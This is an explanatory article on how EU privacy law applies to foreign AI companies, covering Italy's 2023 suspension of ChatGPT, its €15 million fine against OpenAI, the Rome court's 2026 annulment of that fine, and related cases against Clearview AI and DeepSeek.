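# European regulators' actions against OpenAI and DeepSeek

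## How EU privacy law applies to AI companies outside Europe

Since 2023, authorities in several European countries have tried to apply the European Union's privacy law to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot has the same name. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted early against both companies, which responded in opposite ways. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). DeepSeek told the Garante in January 2025 that EU privacy law did not apply to it, according to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, a legal commentary on the case.

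The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has been in force since 2018. A company's location has little bearing on whether the GDPR applies to it, but matters much more to which authority may act and whether that authority can enforce its orders.

### Personal data in a chatbot

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, an email address or an online identifier. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be available, given the cost, the time required and current technology. The law does not cover anonymous information, which nobody could trace back to a person in this way. "Processing" means nearly anything done with data, including collecting, storing, sharing or deleting it.

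The controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data, has most of the duties under the law. It needs a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override, and it has to tell people what it is doing with their data. An independent public body called a data protection authority enforces these duties in each country (in Germany, in each federal state).

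A chatbot's developer handles personal data both when it trains the model and when it runs the service. A language model learns from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web, and that text includes people's names, jobs, opinions and illnesses. Copying it is itself processing of personal data, because the legal definition has no exception for information that is already public. Once the service is running, users type in questions about their own health or work, the company keeps account details and logs, and the answers may contain statements about real people, some of them false. Poland's authority opened its investigation of ChatGPT after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about biographical details that the chatbot had invented.

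It is less clear whether a finished model itself contains personal data. A model consists of numbers rather than stored documents, but some models can reproduce pieces of their training text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree on common interpretations, said in a December 2024 opinion that the answer depends on the individual case. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the opinion the first Europe-wide framework on the subject. Under the opinion, a developer that calls its model anonymous has to show that the likelihood of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant.

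### Reach without an office

If a company has an establishment in the EU, meaning a real and stable presence such as a working subsidiary, the GDPR covers any processing it does in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. Under Article 3(2), the law also applies to companies without such a presence when their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, free or paid, or to monitoring the behaviour of people there.

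A company is not offering goods or services to people in the EU merely because they can open its website. The regulation's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, give examples of signs that a company intends to serve them, such as letting people order in a local language or currency or mentioning customers in the EU. It is hard to argue that a chatbot that registers users in Italy and answers them in Italian is merely accessible there. Monitoring includes tracking people on the internet, particularly to build profiles of them.

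Article 3(2) applies less clearly to training data. Under its offer-of-services test, a company must offer services to "such data subjects", meaning the people in the EU whose data it processes, but many people whose words end up in training data have never used a chatbot. An authority can argue that collecting their data is still related to the offer because the service could not exist without the data, while a developer can argue that the offer and the data must concern the same people. The wording does not obviously exclude either reading.

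The EDPB stresses in its guidelines on territorial scope that once Article 3(2) applies, the whole regulation does. Article 27 adds a duty only for companies in this position, which must appoint, in writing, a representative in one of the EU countries where the people concerned live. Authorities and members of the public can then contact the representative as well as the company, or instead of it. The only exceptions are for public bodies and for occasional, low-risk processing, and a popular chatbot is unlikely to qualify. Under Article 27(5), appointing a representative does not prevent legal action against the company itself.

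Separate rules cover sending personal data to countries outside the EU (Articles 44 to 46). A company may do so if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately, or if the company provides safeguards, such as standard contract clauses, that leave people with enforceable rights. The Commission has not made that finding for China.

### What an authority can do

An authority usually begins by asking questions. It can order a company or its representative to supply any information the authority needs, and it can demand access to data and premises. Companies must cooperate on request.

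If the company's answers are unsatisfactory or it does not reply, the authority can take corrective measures under Article 58(2). It can issue a reprimand, order the company to bring its processing into compliance in a specified way by a specified date, order it to erase data, or suspend data flows to a country outside the EU. A limitation order under Article 58(2)(f) goes further by restricting or banning the processing, temporarily or permanently. The authority can also impose fines, either in addition to these measures or instead of them, subject to two ceilings.

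| Infringement | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|
| Failing in organisational duties, such as appointing a representative, cooperating with the authority or keeping data secure | 2% of worldwide annual turnover, or €10 million if that is higher |
| Breaking the basic principles, processing without a legal basis, denying people their rights, sending data abroad unlawfully, or disobeying an authority's order | 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher |

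In both rows, the fixed sum is the maximum fine for companies with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and the percentage sets the maximum for larger companies. Authorities can impose less than the maximum. Each fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the authority must weigh factors such as the gravity of the infringement, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

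### One authority or all of them

Under Article 55, each authority exercises its powers on the territory of its own country. If a company has no establishment in the EU, any national authority can therefore open its own case about the same product, reach its own decision and set its own fine. Appointing a representative does not change this, because the EDPB does not regard a representative as an establishment. OpenAI was in this position in the spring of 2023, when authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT.

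A company that does have an EU establishment gets the benefit of the one-stop-shop, the GDPR rule that puts its cross-border cases under a single lead authority. The procedure, set out mainly in Articles 56 and 60, runs like this:

1. The authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment becomes the lead authority for processing that affects people in more than one country. Where there are several establishments, the main one is normally the company's central administration in the EU.
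2. The lead authority investigates. On that processing, the company deals with no other authority.
3. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection.
4. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute by a binding vote.
5. The lead authority adopts the decision, and the company must carry it out in all its EU establishments.

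OpenAI has been under this system through its Irish subsidiary since 15 February 2024, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish DPC) is its lead authority.

There are two exceptions. Under Article 56(2), a national authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country, or that substantially affects people only there. It must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case over. Under Article 66, an authority may in exceptional circumstances act at once, without going through the lead authority, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. If it thinks final measures are urgent, it can ask the EDPB for a binding decision, due within two weeks.

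On paper, then, a company is worse off staying out of the EU, because it faces more regulators and still has all the same duties. This holds only if the regulators' decisions have consequences for the company.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

A European privacy authority can issue an order against a company in the United States or China, but it cannot send anyone to the company's offices to enforce it. The standard example is Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of the collection, chiefly to police forces. Clearview says it has more than 60 billion photographs, according to the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports that France then added €5.2 million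 because the company sent no proof that it had complied with the first decision. Fortune (2024) reported a Dutch fine of €30.5 million in September 2024 and a ban on using Clearview in the Netherlands. The fines total €95.7 million.

Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms, found that Clearview had paid nothing toward the fines by April 2025 and found no sign that it had deleted Europeans' data. In October 2025, noyb said Clearview was still ignoring the fines and bans, and no later report of a payment has come to light.

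European regulators have had trouble even serving documents on Clearview, partly because it never appointed a representative under Article 27. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on the company, also identifies this as an obstacle. The Greek authority therefore sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, which noted in September 2024 that nobody had come to receive it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. By April 2025, a member of the Garante was seeking the US Federal Trade Commission's help to notify the company, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

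Delivery would not get the fine paid either. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not even begin collection, because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. No treaty provides for American courts to collect the fine on its behalf. The EDPB's *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023), which the board commissioned from outside lawyers, had already warned that many countries, including the United States, do not enforce foreign administrative penalties unless a treaty obliges them to. A Greek official said of the €20 million, "We don't expect to get the payment." The authority had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic weight.

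Clearview's position is much like DeepSeek's. It argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no place of business and no customers in the EU. It did not challenge the EU decisions in court, but it did challenge a British fine of more than £7.5 million under the UK's version of the GDPR. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) traces the case. A tribunal held in 2023 that the British regulator had no jurisdiction, a higher tribunal partly reversed that in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. One issue is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour or only supplies clients who do, and whether supplying them is enough for the law to apply. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. A ruling would not bind authorities in the EU, though the judges are interpreting the EU text as well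 as the British one.

The Dutch authority has also threatened to fine Clearview's potential customers in the Netherlands, and has been investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, reasoning that criminal procedure can be used against individuals, especially if they travel to Europe.

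Clearview is an extreme case and may not be a good guide to other companies. It says it has no European customers, so a ban has little effect on it, whereas a chatbot company that wants European users could lose them. An office in the EU puts a company within the courts' reach but does not guarantee prompt payment. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish DPC has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. The delay arises because an Irish fine becomes payable only after a court has confirmed it.

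The EU's AI Act, a separate law of 2024, regulates AI models and systems whether or not they involve personal data. Before putting a general-purpose model (the kind that underlies a chatbot) on the EU market, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (Romano), and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The 2026 amendments covered in Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) changed the schedule for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

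## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 and the fine of 2024

On 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The bug lasted nine hours and affected 1.2% of the people who used ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, during that time, including up to 440 in Italy. These details come from decision 755, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), in which the Garante fined OpenAI.

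The Garante opened an investigation after press reports of the bug, which soon became a minor part of the case. The regulator had four larger concerns. OpenAI did not properly tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data. It appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people. And nothing kept children under 13 from using the service, although OpenAI's terms barred them.

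On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order provisionally barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the authority's board ratified it on 8 April. OpenAI then cut off access from Italy. The Garante had not ordered internet providers to block the site, so the suspension depended on the company's cooperation from the first day.

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. Its top managers spoke with the authority's board by video on 5 April, and by 7 April the company had asked the authority to lift the order.

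### The nine conditions

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met seven conditions, and set later deadlines for two more. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all nine, grouped here by subject.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI trains its models on their data, with a link that people can read before they register (conditions 1 and 4) | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
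| Tools for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and for having false personal data corrected or erased (2, 3 and 6) | 30 April | Put objection and erasure forms online; took correction requests by email or form while it continued its research |
| Consent or legitimate interest, and no longer the contract with users, as the legal basis for training on users' data (5) | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
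| An age gate that relies on the age people declare (7) | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| A plan for verifying ages (8) | 31 May, in operation by 30 September | Chose Yoti, an outside age-checking company |
| An information campaign in the main Italian media, agreed with the Garante (9) | 15 May | Published an interview and newspaper notices without the Garante's agreement |

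OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements. ChatGPT became available again in Italy that day, two days before the deadline, as the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano noted.

Some of OpenAI's fixes were limited. If it could not correct a false statement about someone by further training, it stopped ChatGPT from giving out that person's information. The Garante had allowed for erasure where correction was technically impossible, but filtering the answers does not remove anything from the model. The age gate refused users who said they were under 13 and admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed, so a child could pass it by entering a false birth year.

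The later age checks were meant to close that gap. In May OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. By November, after a short trial, OpenAI had settled on three methods, all run by Yoti for users in Italy. Users could take a selfie so that software could estimate their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a temporary 30-pence charge on a credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only the result. OpenAI put the average error of the selfie method at 1.79 years, which matters much more for a user of 12 than for one of 40.

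### The campaign that failed

The ninth condition required OpenAI to inform people through radio, television, newspapers and the internet that it had probably collected their data and that they could ask the company to erase it. The campaign was meant for people who had never used ChatGPT. They had no reason to visit OpenAI's website and would not see a notice there, even if the company had trained its models on their old blog posts.

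On 15 May, the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had carried out the required campaign. *La Repubblica* had interviewed its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI had bought space in that paper and in *La Stampa* and put up a web page. It also proposed an educational video that the Garante could publish through its own channels. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the regulator beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. In June the Garante called the newspaper and television plans below expectations and refused to let the campaign use its logo.

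OpenAI later attributed the failure to a misunderstanding. It argued that it had no marketing department at the time and that the order of 11 April already contained the main points of the message. But the condition explicitly required agreement with the Garante, and a few notices in two newspapers were unlikely to reach most of the country.

### What the suspension cost users

Critics objected that the order deprived Italians of a useful tool. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. The best-known attempt to measure their loss is *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by the Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023). They followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared changes in Italy with those in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available.

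According to the paper's abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. The result behind this figure is much narrower. It covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install, and only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of these programmers published a release, and the suspension lowered that share by about 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared after two business days.

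The economists thought programmers had lost the time looking for ways around the block. In Italy, searches for virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52.2 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest on Monday 3 April, and by an average of 20.6 points over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides its users' location, was about 9.4% higher than the economists' model predicted it would have been without the suspension.

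A year later the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one that came to a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used data from more than 36,000 GitHub accounts, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the suspension. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italian users closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and other tasks listed on a project). Less experienced programmers became more productive without ChatGPT. In the first two business days they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This may be because the chatbot of early 2023 often wrote code with errors that beginners could not spot, or because it distracted them.

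The question is not settled. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also compares programmers in Italy with those in other countries, puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%. The estimate allows for the possibility that people who got round the block made the effect look smaller than it was. All three papers study programmers, who are better than most people at getting round a block and could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant the order did not affect. The papers do not show how four weeks without ChatGPT affected other users, such as students or translators.

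At a hearing in 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had given non-users a way to object to training only after the Garante intervened. It had also offered its objection and erasure form to users across Europe, although the Garante had asked for this only for people connecting from Italy. These gains seem to outweigh the harm from a short interruption, whose effects were small and disputed in the only group anyone has measured.

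A broader complaint is that strict enforcement delays the release of new models in Europe. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, Euronews, July 2026) reported that EU data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption" and had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced releases. The underlying study, GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), compared release dates in the United States, the EU and the UK for 375 models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, but did not measure adoption.

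The 11% covers delays and non-releases in the EU for any reason, including shortages of computing power and missing language support. The figure for the UK, which has similar privacy law, was 7%. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets to regulation, mainly data protection law. They suggest that the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance explain the gap with the UK. This gives the critics some support, but the study does not isolate the effect of Italy's order or any other single measure. Delays also became rarer over time, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

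### Inquiries elsewhere and the EDPB taskforce

The Spanish, French, Polish and German inquiries of 2023 did not interrupt the service, but they added to OpenAI's workload. The company told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees early that year and was answering questions from many authorities at once.

On 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EDPB created a taskforce on ChatGPT to help national authorities coordinate. The taskforce had no power to fine OpenAI or give it orders. Its report, published in May 2024, dealt partly with false answers. OpenAI trains a model to produce likely text, which may be inaccurate, but people tend to believe it. The taskforce concluded that OpenAI must explain clearly how unreliable the answers are, and that doing so does not exempt it from the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

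### The decision of November 2024

The Garante sent OpenAI its formal charges in January 2024, adopted decision 755 on 2 November and published it on 20 December. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary and came under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, so the Garante ruled only on violations that it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It sent its files on anything ongoing to the Irish DPC.

OpenAI made the same defence in most of its answers. It said it had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and had not planned or foreseen a major consumer service. It added that the interface was only in English and that Italy was not a target market. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only after people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service.

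The Garante replied that an offer depends on what the company does, not on customers discovering the service. It held that the law applied from the first day because OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use service online for the whole world. This is debatable, since a website being accessible from the EU is not enough to count as an offer. The dispute matters less for the later months, because OpenAI had paying subscribers in Italy by March 2023.

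The Garante found five violations.

1. *The unreported breach.* A company must report a personal data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours where possible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI told the Irish DPC about the bug on 23 March 2023 and assumed that the Irish would pass the news on. It explained that it was then setting up its Irish subsidiary. The Garante answered that the subsidiary did not yet exist, so OpenAI should have reported to every authority whose residents were affected.

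2. *No legal basis in time.* OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before the launch. It had begun the paperwork on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. The company answered that it had not needed one earlier, because the GDPR had not yet applied.

3. *Poor information.* At the end of March 2023 the privacy policy was in English only, and new users came to the link too late to read it before entering their details. It told users that OpenAI might use their data to "improve" its services, which few would have understood to mean training a language model, and it told non-users nothing. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up warning in ChatGPT and to more than 170 posts and papers it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have gone looking for a company's research papers, particularly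 a company that had not expected them as customers.

4. *No age checks.* OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users under 18, but the company had no means of checking ages or permission. It replied that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, that it filtered harmful answers for everyone, and that no law required age verification. The Garante accepted that Europe had no common standard for such checks but did not accept this as a reason for having none. It dropped a related charge under Article 8, on children's consent, because OpenAI relied on its contract with users and not on consent.

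5. *The failed campaign.* Here the violation was disobeying the Garante's own order of 11 April. OpenAI maintained that it had acted in good faith and in proportion to what the Garante had asked.

The Garante referred the accuracy complaint, one of the four original concerns, to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because ChatGPT was still producing false statements about people in February 2024. It also referred the question of whether legitimate interest is a valid legal basis for training, which is by far the most important question for other developers. The Garante held that OpenAI had chosen its legal basis too late, but did not decide whether that basis was valid.

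### How the Garante arrived at €15 million

A fine under the GDPR requires intent or negligence. OpenAI argued that it had shown neither, because it had improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante held that considering the law only after a product succeeds is itself negligent, and that on this scale the negligence was serious.

OpenAI also pointed out that the violations had lasted only four months and that it had received no complaints or requests from users during them. The Garante gave it little credit for the short duration, since the violations had ended only because of the emergency order. The Garante also found that people had in practice been unable to exercise their rights because they lacked information, which may explain why nobody complained.

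The Garante treated the failings on legal basis, information and age checks as one course of conduct. Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, the total fine for linked violations cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious of them. The Garante fined the other two violations separately. OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion (€948 million), so the GDPR's limits of 4% and 2% of turnover come to roughly €37.9 million and €19 million.

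| Violation | Gravity, according to the Garante | Highest possible fine | Fine imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, information and age checks together | High | €37.9 million | €9,000,000 |
| Unreported breach | Low | €19 million | €320,000 |
| Failed campaign | High | €37.9 million | €5,680,000 |
| Total | | | €15,000,000 |

The total fine is about 1.58% of OpenAI's turnover. The Garante explained which factors it weighed, but not how much each raised or lowered the fine. It counted the lack of safeguards at launch and the competitive advantage OpenAI had gained against the company. It gave credit for the new privacy notice, the age gate and the limits on personal data in training, some of which it had itself demanded in April 2023.

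More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's botched publicity campaign. That portion was almost eighteen times the amount for failing to report the breach that had started the case.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run the campaign again, this time for six months on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan, and the Garante had to approve the content before it ran. The messages were to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data from users and non-users, and how people can object or have their data erased. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying €7.5 million, half the fine, within 60 days. It went to court instead, and in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine.

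## Why a Rome court annulled the OpenAI fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled decision 755 because the Garante no longer had the power to adopt it. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted OpenAI's first ground, which concerned the Garante's competence, and did not examine the other nine. The question of whether OpenAI broke the GDPR when it launched ChatGPT therefore remains undecided.

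The result depended on the order of a few events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | The bug exposes ChatGPT users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens proceedings to impose a sanction |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish DPC notifies OpenAI that it recognises OpenAI Ireland as an establishment |
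| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts the fine |

OpenAI Ireland was recognised as an establishment almost eleven months after it was incorporated. Registering a company does not in itself create an establishment. OpenAI claimed to have had one "at least" from 15 February 2024, and the judge used that date.

On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine while the case was pending, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. OpenAI's appeal had already suspended the order to run a new publicity campaign. The final judgment cancelled the guarantee and, because the legal questions were new, left each side to pay its own legal costs.

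### Which date counts

Both sides accepted that the Irish DPC had been OpenAI's lead authority since 15 February 2024, but they disagreed about who had jurisdiction over violations that had ended before then. The Garante applied the rules as they stood when each violation ended, before OpenAI had an EU establishment and a lead authority. On this view, the Garante could keep jurisdiction over those violations and had to refer only ongoing ones to the DPC.

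OpenAI argued that jurisdiction depended on the date of the decision. It had an Irish establishment by November 2024, so it said only the Irish DPC could lead a case about users across Europe, regardless of when the violations occurred.

The GDPR does not explicitly deal with a company that sets up in the EU while a case against it is under way. The judge therefore relied on the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority*. Under the opinion, a company that creates an EU establishment during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop. The first authority must transfer the case to the new lead authority unless it has already adopted a final decision. The first authority's earlier acts remain valid, and the lead authority can use the evidence already collected.

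The judge acknowledged that the opinion is not primary EU law but treated it as an authoritative guide. She concluded that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have transferred them all to the Irish regulator twenty days later.

### The word "mainly"

The Garante relied on paragraph 16 of the same opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts over time, such as operating for months without a proper privacy notice. A continuous infringement is a series of similar acts. The Garante inferred that the first authority keeps jurisdiction over completed violations.

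The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the EDPB as observing that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long violation, not as excluding violations that have ended.

She is right about the adverb, but the rest of the sentence is less helpful to her. The EDPB explained that, for such a change to occur, infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time". In fact only the investigation needs to last, since a company can miss a 72-hour reporting deadline and open an EU office a year later, while the regulator is still working on the case. The EDPB seems to have been thinking mainly of long violations. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce also referred specifically to "continuing or continuous" infringements when it wrote in 2024 that pending cases should move to the lead authority. The judge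 did not discuss that passage.

Her practical argument is stronger. A court has to settle which authority was competent before it turns to the merits. If competence depended on whether a violation had ended, the court would have to examine the violation to decide whether the authority had been entitled to examine it. Lawyers also often disagree about when a violation ends, so several regulators could each end up handling part of the same case. The Garante had already divided the case this way, even on the single issue of OpenAI's legal basis for training.

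The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The judge considered this irrelevant because the GDPR had not changed during the case, only the fact of whether OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland.

She found further support in the fact that some other European authorities had opened cases about the same conduct but had since dropped them and sent their files to Dublin. She cited this as confirmation after setting out her main reasons, which seems about the right weight to give it. The transfers show how other regulators understood the rule, but a regulator may be glad to hand over a difficult case whether or not the law requires it.

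The Garante could not rely on any exception to the one-stop-shop because the case was not purely Italian, the fine was not an urgent provisional measure, and Ireland's regulator had not declined to take the case.

The judgment's last argument is harder to accept. The judge cited two rulings in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, had based the Garante's power on a company's presence in Italy, and she noted that OpenAI had no presence there. If this were a general requirement, the Garante could not fine any foreign company without an Italian office, even one that the GDPR covers because it offers services to people in Italy. Such a requirement would also be hard to reconcile with her finding that the Garante had opened the case lawfully.

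### What the court did not decide

The nine grounds the court did not examine covered almost everything else in dispute: whether the GDPR applied to ChatGPT from its first day, whether OpenAI had committed each of the five violations, and whether the fine and the campaign were proportionate. In one of them, a fallback argument on competence, OpenAI said that the violations were continuing even as the Garante described them, and fell to the regulator in Dublin. The Garante could therefore have lost at least part of the case even if the judge had accepted its distinction.

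Only days earlier, a Luxembourg court had annulled a much larger fine of €746 million against Amazon. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, that court largely upheld the findings against the company but faulted the regulator for not properly assessing fault and proportionality, and invited it to reconsider the case. The Garante cannot fix its decision that way, because better reasoning would not restore its competence.

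According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, decision 755 was the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe about the period when companies launched generative AI to the public. No other authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's first months, from November 2022 to March 2023. Some descriptions exaggerate how unusual the decision was. In 2025 the Garante also fined another generative AI company under the GDPR. Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, was fined €5 million, and the Rome judgment does not affect that fine.

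### Whether Ireland can punish the launch

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), published on the European Law Blog, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga object that there may now be no authority that can punish what OpenAI did in those months. They point out that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in the EU, and OpenAI acted before it had one. In their view, excluding the Garante therefore doesn't give any other authority competence.

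The unreported bug is the clearest example, because the 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed on 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary and almost eleven months before the Irish DPC recognised that subsidiary.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It expects the Irish DPC to deal with the alleged violations and writes that the case file "merely changes hands".

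The wording of the GDPR supports Christakis and Monga's position. A lead authority is competent for cross-border processing, which the regulation defines as processing "in the context of the activities" of one or more establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The judge quoted the definition but did not explain how it could apply to processing from that time.

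The EDPB's opinion supports the law firm's position. Under it, "every pending proceeding" continues before the new lead authority, which would be pointless if that authority could not decide the case. Conversely, the EDPB said that if a company closes its only EU establishment during an investigation, its processing stops being cross-border and each national authority regains its full powers. In both situations, the EDPB goes by where the company is established now, not where it was at the time of the violation.

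The opinion is therefore better read as supporting the Irish authority's competence, but an opinion cannot override the regulation. Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may be for the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would bind authorities and courts throughout the EU.

### Could other companies copy OpenAI?

Christakis and Monga also worry that other companies could use the judgment to avoid fines. They give the example of DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces about a dozen national investigations. If it set up an establishment and had it recognised a month before one of the authorities issued a fine, then under the Rome court's reasoning that fine and all the other pending ones would fall. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) says any foreign provider could do the same, choosing the country with the most congenial regulator.

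The European Data Protection Board anticipated part of this problem. It required companies to prove that their establishment is real and lasting, and told authorities to check, so that companies could not move on paper, for example to a letterbox office in Dublin, just to change regulator.

A real subsidiary also gives European regulators a company within reach of an EU court, which they have never had with Clearview AI. One of the EDPB's reasons for the transfer rule was that the new lead authority can enforce its decision because the company has an establishment on its territory. The rule also provides a date that is easy to check and makes it less likely that two authorities, or none, will claim a case.

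These are good reasons for the rule, and they answer much of the worry about copying, but a company can still gain an advantage through timing. It can wait to see which authorities are investigating it and then choose a different one, as long as it gets its subsidiary recognised before any of them reaches a final decision. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition "a strategic lever for risk management". An authority can protect itself mainly by finishing quickly. The Garante had more than ten months between its emergency order and the recognition of OpenAI Ireland, but formally charged the company only in the last three weeks of that period.

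The court did not find that OpenAI had set up in Ireland to escape the Italian case. OpenAI incorporated the subsidiary four days after the bug, but six days before the Garante's first order. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the later transfer of European data processing to Ireland as an attempt to come under the Irish DPC, as Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had done. OpenAI had an obvious reason to want a single regulator, since it was answering questions from several.

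### What has happened since

The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 without the court's reasons and could not yet decide whether to appeal. The full reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). An appeal would go directly to the Court of Cassation, as did an appeal over another Garante sanction that the court heard in June (Corte di Cassazione, 2026).

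No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, though an unreported appeal is possible. Even a successful appeal would not be enough to restore the fine permanently, because the courts would still have to consider OpenAI's other nine grounds.

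No Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch had appeared by then either. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced that year, none of them into OpenAI. They concern a children's hospital service, TikTok's transfers of data to China, and the use of people's posts on X to train AI.

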